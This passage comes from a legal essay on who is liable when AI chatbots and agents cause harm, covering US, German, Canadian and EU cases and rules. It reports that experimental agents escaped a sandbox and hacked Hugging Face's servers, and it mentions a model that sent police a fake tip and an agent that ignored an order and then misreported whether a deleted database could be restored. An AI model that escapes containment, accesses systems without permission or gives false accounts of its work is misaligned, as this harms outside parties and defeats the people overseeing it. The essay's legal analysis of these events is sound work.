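Judge Cason also considered the disclaimers when deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The judge found no malice, partly because OpenAI had made substantial efforts to avoid errors and to warn users about those that remained. OpenAI's expert called these efforts "industry-leading", and Walters did not dispute the testimony.

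Walters could not prove ordinary negligence either. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system that it knew would produce false statements. Judge Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability. Walters had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, which his claim required. A developer could offer its warnings as evidence of reasonable care in a closer case, but the ruling does not establish that warnings alone are enough.

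Walters also conceded that he had lost nothing. In a post on his blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman called the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He observed that if such warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little point in suing a chatbot's developer for defamation. He also noted that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

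A stronger case would involve a reader who believed the answer. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, reads a false report of theft and withdraws an offer worth $40,000 a year. The employer saw the same warning as Riehl but had no inside knowledge that would make the answer look odd. The applicant has a real loss and, as a private person, would normally need to prove only negligence to recover it. The developer could still argue that a reasonable employer would have checked, but not that the answer misled nobody.

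### Google's search summaries in Germany

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. An overview had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the error as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual. Search engines have some protection in most countries because they only point to other people's websites, but the Munich court held that an overview is Google's own content, so Google is directly liable for it.

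According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026), Google argued that users generally understand that AI answers may be inaccurate and that they can check them. The court rejected this argument. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports the court's reasoning that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer. Google offers overviews so that people can get an answer without reading several websites, and it can hardly count on them to read those websites and correct the overview.

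The publishers had another advantage over Walters. They had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, so Google knew about this particular falsehood but did not correct the overview. OpenAI had known only that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes.

The publishers won a temporary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, but no damages. Google announced an appeal and stressed that the decision was not final, according to the magazine Security Management.

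### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days but got no refund.

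Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the website, but it did not explain why customers should have to check one page against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare with taxes and charges.

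Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected this defence as unproven. His decision mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong. A clear warning beside the chatbot's answer might have made Moffatt's reliance on it look less reasonable, although the answer's link to the correct page did not help the airline.

### Why the outcomes differ

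The rulings differ more because of who read the answers and what was claimed than because they come from three legal systems. Riehl was an experienced user who doubted the chatbot's answer, while Moffatt believed the one he received and spent C$1,630 on flights. The Munich court had to consider anyone who might search for the publishers, and most of them would have had no special reason to doubt what they read.

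The companies had also invited different degrees of trust. ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything, and Riehl had asked it about a lawsuit too recent to be in its training data. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own fares, which a customer could expect the airline to know.

Finally, the claimants had to prove different things. Walters needed evidence of fault and had none. Moffatt had to show carelessness, which was easier because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding it at fault, so the publishers could win however hard Google had tried to avoid errors. Under that rule, Walters might have done better if he had only wanted OpenAI to stop repeating the accusation.

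### Whether a chatbot is a product

People who suffer bodily injury in the United States often rely on product liability, but whether software is a product is unsettled. The fullest answer for a chatbot is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months using Character.AI, an app in which people converse with fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so she decided only that the law allows such claims.

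The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida's strict liability rule lists examples of products, such as cars and chairs, but doesn't define the term. Judge Conway therefore looked at earlier decisions about games, films and websites, in which courts had separated a product from the ideas it conveys. One court had refused to treat a violent video game as a product when a mother claimed it had inspired her son's killer.

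Judge Conway found a closer comparison in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A driver for Lyft, a ride-hailing company, had hit the claimant, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court accepted that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. The claimant was not a party to Lyft's terms, and most third parties harmed by an agent would likewise not be parties to the agent's terms.

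Garcia complained about what the characters had written. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The judge was responding to the objection that a missing age check harms nobody by itself, and that any harm came through the characters' words. Distinguishing design from words gives claimants a strong incentive to frame their complaints as being about design, even where the words caused the harm.

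The defendants argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output, which might have ended the case if the argument had succeeded. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage.

Judge Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read warnings. The judge found no rule that requires claimants to allege a history of heeding warnings. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers. Her claim therefore concerned a warning to parents, who might never see the user's screens.

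A contract with the user was little help to the defendants. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and Garcia cancelled any that her son had made. This issue arose only in her claim over the subscription fees and personal data he had given the company, and Judge Conway also let that claim proceed.

Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that a company that makes a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the company takes a substantial part in building the component into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia made such a claim against Google, alleging that it had contributed technology and computing power to Character.AI, and Judge Conway found this sufficient. Under this rule, a person injured by one company's agent might have a claim against the developer that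 supplied the model, even without a contract with that developer.

In July 2025 Judge Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms on 7 January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman suggested that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope. He thought it equally possible that such lawsuits would eventually destroy the AI industry.

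Other courts have disagreed over whether similar software is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California state court dismissed a design claim against Meta because it regarded Facebook as closer to a service than a product. A federal court in the same state declined to classify whole social media platforms and considered each disputed feature separately. The European Union has avoided this uncertainty by including software in its new definition of a product.

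### Misuse and terms of use in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they claim defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death, relying heavily on its terms of use. It blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and required users under 18 to have parental consent. OpenAI also cited a limitation of liability provision in which users agree not to rely on output as "a sole source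 of truth". It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

The limitation of liability is probably the weakest of these defences. The words OpenAI cited are a usage warning written as a promise by the user. Under § 18 of the Restatement, a contract term cannot bar a valid product liability claim for bodily harm. If a minor dies, California also lets the heirs or personal representative cancel the minor's contracts.

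Misuse is a separate defence that does not depend on a contract. Manufacturers are not liable for harm from uses they could not reasonably have expected, because they cannot design against dangers they cannot foresee. In California, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. For example, someone who props up a car with a chair has little basis for blaming the maker if the chair collapses. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is also misuse, but chair makers know that people do this, so a jury can consider whether the chair should have been stronger.

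The defence therefore fails if the misuse was foreseeable, and a written ban does not make the banned conduct unforeseeable. Companies usually ban things because they expect some users to do them. Raine's parents can argue that OpenAI prohibited requests about self-harm because it expected to receive them. They can also cite the 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a danger and that OpenAI had not designed it to do more.

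Even foreseeable misuse can reduce damages, because California applies comparative fault to strict product liability as well as negligence. OpenAI pleaded both comparative fault and misuse, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. Juries normally compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age, which makes a large reduction less likely.

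OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused the death may be a better defence. It depends on medical history, the full conversations and expert opinion, and hardly at all on the terms of use.

### The ChatGPT lawsuits at the end of 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits about psychological harm as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one judge could manage them together. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", and if the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims.

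If ChatGPT is a product, the families must still show that its design was defective. National Law Review notes that this may be difficult because developers cannot trace a particular answer to a particular instruction in the program. It is less difficult for the safeguards around the model, such as an age check or a rule that ends a dangerous conversation, because an expert can describe them and a rival company can build them.

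OpenAI also faces lawsuits outside the coordinated group. In a federal case over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the case for the state proceedings. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A developer that warns its users about one danger may therefore be liable for failing to warn about another.

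Terms of use matter least when the victim never used the product. In May 2026 the estate of a person killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. OpenAI could make these arguments about foreseeability and duty even if it had no terms of use.

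A user's agreement also cannot remove the risk of government lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

A wrong sentence usually does harm only after someone believes it, so advice to check it can prevent the harm. Riehl had time to find out that ChatGPT was wrong, and nobody lost anything in the meantime. But an agent may finish a harmful action before anyone can check it, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Judge Cason's reasoning about what a reader would believe therefore cannot protect a developer whose agent deletes a file, because the file disappears whether or not anyone trusted the agent.

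The reasoning still applies to an agent's reports about its own work. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that Jason Lemkin could not restore his deleted database. A user who immediately gave up on restoring the data, and so lost it for good, would have to explain why it was reasonable to believe an agent that had just ignored an order.

The Munich court's answer to Google may apply even more strongly to agents. A person can often check a search summary by opening a few links, but if they had to check every step of an agent that takes hundreds, they would lose much of the reason for using it. US courts do not have to follow a German ruling, but a jury could easily accept the same argument, especially if the developer had advertised that the agent works unattended.

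*Moffatt* is more important for deployers. If a small firm's booking agent promises a client a refund, the firm is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. A disclaimer on the firm's website might make the client's reliance on that promise look less reasonable. But if the agent cancels the client's appointment, there is no statement that the client relied on or could have checked.

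Agents may also fit product liability better than chatbots do. In Garcia, the court had to separate the app's design from its words. An agent's command that overheats a printer conveys no idea to a reader, so the exception for ideas and expressions should rarely matter for agents.

Banning certain uses protects the developer of an agent no better than it protects the developer of a chatbot. If a developer forbids users to connect a preview version to live systems but can see from its logs that thousands do, it can no longer call the practice unforeseeable. It can still argue that users who broke the ban should bear more of the fault.

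A developer can give users back the chance to doubt an agent by making it pause before an irreversible step and show what it is about to do. If the agent asks for permission to delete a named live database and the user agrees, the user will find it hard to blame the developer. The developer gets much less protection if the request appears among a hundred routine ones, or if the agent describes the live database as a test copy.

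## Experimental agents that harm strangers: the attack on Hugging Face

Asking a user for permission can protect a developer only if the agent has a user. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had no user, because OpenAI was running them in its own tests. Hugging Face had not accepted any terms for these agents or seen any warning about them.

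OpenAI does not deny the attack. On 21 July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Two plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, and the dispute is over whether it broke the law. Much of what they say about OpenAI's knowledge and motives is allegation. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff, and no one in these suits is seeking damages on its behalf.

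### A nonprofit's claim under California's hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit in New York, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, alleging that it broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The act forbids accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), published by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the complaint in detail.

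Under the hacking statute, only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue for damages. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows claims based on a breach of another statute. Under that law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can get an injunction but not damages.

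LASST says its loss was "dozens of hours" of staff time, which it spent briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. This may be enough, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can rely on staff time it spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could reply that a group like LASST would be giving briefings about AI incidents anyway.

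LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. If LASST proves this sequence, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect an escape. But that would not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

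LASST wants the court, among other orders, to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not, which he attributed to "structural reasons". Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the case appeared to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

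### California's claims of deception and public nuisance

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November after a formal investigation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, as LASST's case does, but it also alleges deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

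An attorney general suing under the Unfair Competition Law needs to show only that the assurances were likely to deceive the public, so it does not matter whether Hugging Face ever read them. Negligent misrepresentation is harder to prove. That claim failed in the Key Largo case because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

OpenAI could argue that it was describing its research, not advertising a product. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) about its public statements on working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that such statements can influence buyers. A developer's statements about its sandboxes may also influence its customers, even if the sandboxes are not part of anything it sells.

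Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings against it too. He alleges that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

His other claim is public nuisance, which traditionally covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. A state can ask a court to order the defendant to end the nuisance, and it doesn't need a contract or a defective product to do so. Courts disagree about how broadly the claim applies. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after selling them.

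Oklahoma's objection would not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Bonta may have more trouble proving a danger to the public at large, since one attack on one company would be weak evidence of it. He therefore lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health databases, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office the details.

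Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The penalties could depend on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI no more than $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. Penalties for misleading statements can be much larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted each misleading communication separately.

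An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also help Bonta, because the attack was easier to foresee if the labs had identified the problem before July. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

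### What Hugging Face could claim for itself

If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could not rely on the protections that PocketOS's suppliers had. Under section 1708 of the Civil Code, as summarised in a California Assembly analysis, Californians have a duty not to injure one another's person or property even "without contract". No liability cap would apply. OpenAI also could not argue that Hugging Face had skipped the instructions, connected the agent to a live system or accepted the risk, because those arguments concern people who chose to use the product.

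The word "experimental" does not help OpenAI either. It might warn customers to be careful, but strangers cannot take precautions against a test they don't know about. Negligence law also requires more care when an activity is more dangerous, and the experimental model was more dangerous than the public ones. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards in experiments that it includes in its public models. A coalition of 15 states has likewise contended that the experimental model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

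OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for removing the filters. A developer cannot find out how well a model can hack if a filter blocks every attempt, and the public benefits from knowing before the model goes on sale. But once a developer removes the other safeguards, the sandbox and the people monitoring it become most of what protects everyone else.

Hugging Face would probably have to prove negligence, because strict product liability covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had not supplied these agents to anyone. To prove negligence, Hugging Face would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. This would help OpenAI deny that it knowingly broke in, but it would also support an argument that OpenAI was not monitoring its agents properly.

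However, if OpenAI had built a sandbox as good as any expert could reasonably ask for and the agents had still got out, OpenAI would not have been negligent, and Hugging Face would bear its own losses. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. US law already imposes strict liability for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Hugging Face could argue that testing hacking agents without filters belongs in the same category, but courts have mostly confined the rule to activities that threaten physical harm.

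The economic loss rule could also block a negligence claim if the court did not regard the tampering as damage to property. California's hacking statute avoids that problem by letting the owner of a computer system recover losses from a violation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. If Hugging Face spent $500,000 on such checks, it could claim the full amount without showing physical damage, but it would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

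### The defence that California has removed

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Assembly passed the final version of the bill, AB 316, by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it.

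The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". To hold a developer liable for what its agent did, a claimant still has to establish negligence or some other ground for liability, and the defendant keeps every other defence. It can dispute causation and foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

OpenAI can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, but it cannot deny responsibility on the grounds that they acted on their own. The two arguments may be hard to separate because both would rely largely on the same evidence that the agents found a route no human had planned or suggested. A judge may have to tell the jury to consider that evidence when deciding what OpenAI should have expected, but not to treat it as an excuse in itself.

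It is also uncertain how the section applies to the two existing suits. The section refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST could reply that the attack took up its staff's time. Hugging Face would not face this difficulty.

The surviving defence of comparative fault could reduce an award to Hugging Face. Suppose that it lost $500,000 and won a negligence claim, and that the jury assigned fault as follows:

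- 10 per cent to Hugging Face, for failing to protect its credentials
- 20 per cent to a supplier whose faulty software helped the agents escape
- 70 per cent to OpenAI

Hugging Face's share of the fault would reduce its award to $450,000. Hugging Face could collect the full amount from OpenAI, because California holds each wrongdoer liable for all of the economic losses. OpenAI could then try to recover $100,000 from the supplier. A customer with the same loss would be entitled to nothing under the beta clause in OpenAI's business terms. OpenAI could not easily increase Hugging Face's share by pointing to the vulnerability, because Hugging Face can hardly have been careless in failing to fix a flaw that nobody had found.

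The developer's warnings matter again when an agent that harms a stranger has a user. Imagine that a freelance programmer's agent breaks into another company's server and causes the same $500,000 loss. Neither the programmer nor the developer can use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but each can argue that the other was at fault. The developer could show that it had told the programmer to use a sandbox, and the jury might then put 60 per cent of the fault on the programmer and 40 per cent on the developer. If both are liable and the programmer has no money, the hacked company can still collect the full $500,000 from the developer, despite the developer's smaller share of the fault.

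### Laws that require knowledge or intent

Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove every element of the claim. If a statute applies only to people who act knowingly, OpenAI can deny that anyone at the company knew, without mentioning the agents' autonomy.

Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, the Department of Justice must similarly be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not use the act in its current form to bring a charge over these attacks, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Victims can also bring civil claims under the act, but Congress has excluded claims for negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would allege.

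At a Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described how odd this position is. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on the attack. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that contained the defendant's confession.

The substitution changes so much because the law treats employees differently from software. A company is normally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and a court can often treat their knowledge as the company's own. No such rule exists for software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 text from the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. LASST cites a report by METR, a research nonprofit, which found that some agents had described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written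 those words, they would be powerful evidence of what the company knew, but an agent's message is mainly evidence of what OpenAI could have discovered by reading the logs.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Weil calls for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law works better than new rules would.

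Weil's warning is convincing for offences that require knowledge or intent. It is too strong if it also covers civil claims, because a court can find a company negligent even if nobody there intended or knew about the harm. But negligence claims may fail for purely financial losses, and the hacking statutes that would cover those losses require knowledge. A stranger who lost only money might therefore be unable to recover it under either.

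An incident at Anthropic shows the same gap. In October 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, a model sent the police a fake tip during testing. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime in most places, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving it if no human at Anthropic knew about the tip. The police had not accepted Anthropic's terms, and their main loss was probably the time they spent on the tip, which is hard to recover in a negligence claim.

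LASST has an argument that could close the gap without new legislation. According to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), LASST alleges that people at OpenAI acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Courts often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Resuming the tests two days after shutting down a compromised system might be evidence of that belief. LASST would also need evidence that someone chose not to check, and poor monitoring alone would not prove that.

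Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to experience such an attack could say it did not know its agents might carry one out. His argument is persuasive about the general risk, but a court may require that the company knew about the particular break-in. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make developers liable without proof of intent.

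The ban on unauthorised access that LASST wants would have the same problem, because it would cover only *knowing* access. If OpenAI's agents escaped again and nobody at the company noticed, OpenAI could deny breaking that order. But Lotz reports that LASST also wants the court to bar OpenAI from unlawful or unfair business practices in general. Under that wider order, LASST could argue that testing dangerous agents without monitoring them properly was unfair, whatever OpenAI knew.

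## European rules on unfinished software and defective products

US law has no general rule on beta software, so the judges in the American cases had to decide what legal effect the label had. The European Union has such a rule in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices and lets companies release unfinished software for testing on certain conditions. But that rule covers only whether a company may release the software. If the software harms someone, the separate Product Liability Directive largely determines whether the developer must pay, and it makes no exception for betas.

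### When a company may release unfinished software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies directly in all 27 member states. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they may supply software in the EU only if it meets the Act's security requirements, which include secure default settings.

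Under Article 4(3), member states may not block unfinished software that does not meet the Act's requirements, as long as the company supplies it only for the limited period that testing requires. The company must also display a visible notice that the software does not comply and will not be available for any purpose other than testing. The exception does not cover safety components, such as software that stops a machine when someone comes too close.

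Under Recital 37, a company should assess the risks before it releases an alpha version, beta version or release candidate. It should meet the security requirements and deal with vulnerabilities as far as possible, and it should not force users to upgrade to a test version. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding in themselves.

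The Act covers agents that users install, such as a desktop app, and any of the developer's servers that the app needs to work. An agent that people reach only through a website may fall outside the Act, which leaves most cloud services to another EU law. Being free does not exempt an agent that the developer supplies commercially, for example to attract customers to its paid services.

### A preview with three million users

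Suppose a developer releases a coding agent in January 2028 as a "research preview". Eighteen months later, the agent still has that label and has three million users, many of whom pay $20 a month.

The developer would struggle to meet the time limit. Article 4(3) does not set a number of months, but a preview with no test plan or end date looks like an ordinary product. The developer could argue that it replaces the agent every few weeks, so each version is a short test. A regulator could respond that customers have been using the same product under the same name throughout.

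The number of users is easier to defend, because the Act sets no maximum and some faults appear only in heavy use. If the agent deletes the wrong folder once in a million sessions, 10,000 testers each running one session a day would encounter the fault about once in 100 days, while three million would encounter it about three times a day. But finding faults faster also makes it harder to explain why the test has to last 18 months.

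The developer would also have to show that it was supplying the agent only for testing. Bug reports and a record of fixes would help. The Act does not forbid charging for a test version, but subscriptions and advertisements aimed at businesses would suggest that the developer meant people to use the agent for everyday work.

A "research preview" label would not satisfy the notice requirement. A user who reads it learns that the agent is unfinished, but not that it fails to comply with EU security law or is available only for testing.

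A regulator could also ask for the risk assessment and for evidence that the developer had met the security requirements as far as possible. If the agent came with a working sandbox turned off by default, the developer would have to explain why it could not have turned the sandbox on by default.

On these facts the exception would probably not apply, so the developer would have to meet all the requirements. Fines for breaking the main ones can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

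### Testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems mainly by risk, does not apply to research, testing and development before a system's release. This exclusion can cover tests in a developer's laboratory, but not in real-world conditions. A public preview normally counts as a release, even if it is free.

Article 60 sets rules for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems before release, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer needs official approval for its test plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. The test may last six months and be extended once for up to another six. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and it remains liable for any damage under the ordinary rules. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems, so Article 60 does not restrict them. If it did,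 an agent that could permanently delete the only copy of a file would have trouble meeting the requirement that decisions be reversible.

The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including Article 60, were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

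### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The published text gave the date as 9 December until the EU corrected it in May 2026.

Article 4 of the Directive defines software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* reports that Germany's bill to implement the Directive covers software no matter how a company supplies it. An agent that runs on the developer's servers is therefore also a product. OpenAI's argument in the ChatGPT lawsuits that it provides a "software-based service" would not help it under these rules.

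Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A free preview is covered if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and a preview that brings in feedback and future subscribers almost certainly meets that test.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an agent's code is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the code into a paid product is liable for defects in it. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian about to start a beta test of an app, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption.

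It is less clear which law applies to agents that were already available before 9 December 2026. A developer could argue that the old law applies because it placed its agent on the market in 2025. A claimant could reply that a major new version is a new product. The recitals support the claimant if the update substantially modified the agent, for example by giving it powers that the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee, but not if it only fixed a minor bug.

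### Whether a warning can make an agent safe

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Unlike most claimants in US design cases, the injured person does not have to describe a better design, although it may help. The court considers all the circumstances. For an agent, the most important are likely to be:

- how the developer presents the agent, including its label and instructions
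- the ways in which people can reasonably be expected to use it
- its ability to go on learning after release, and the other products it is likely to connect to
- the safety requirements that apply to it, including those on cybersecurity

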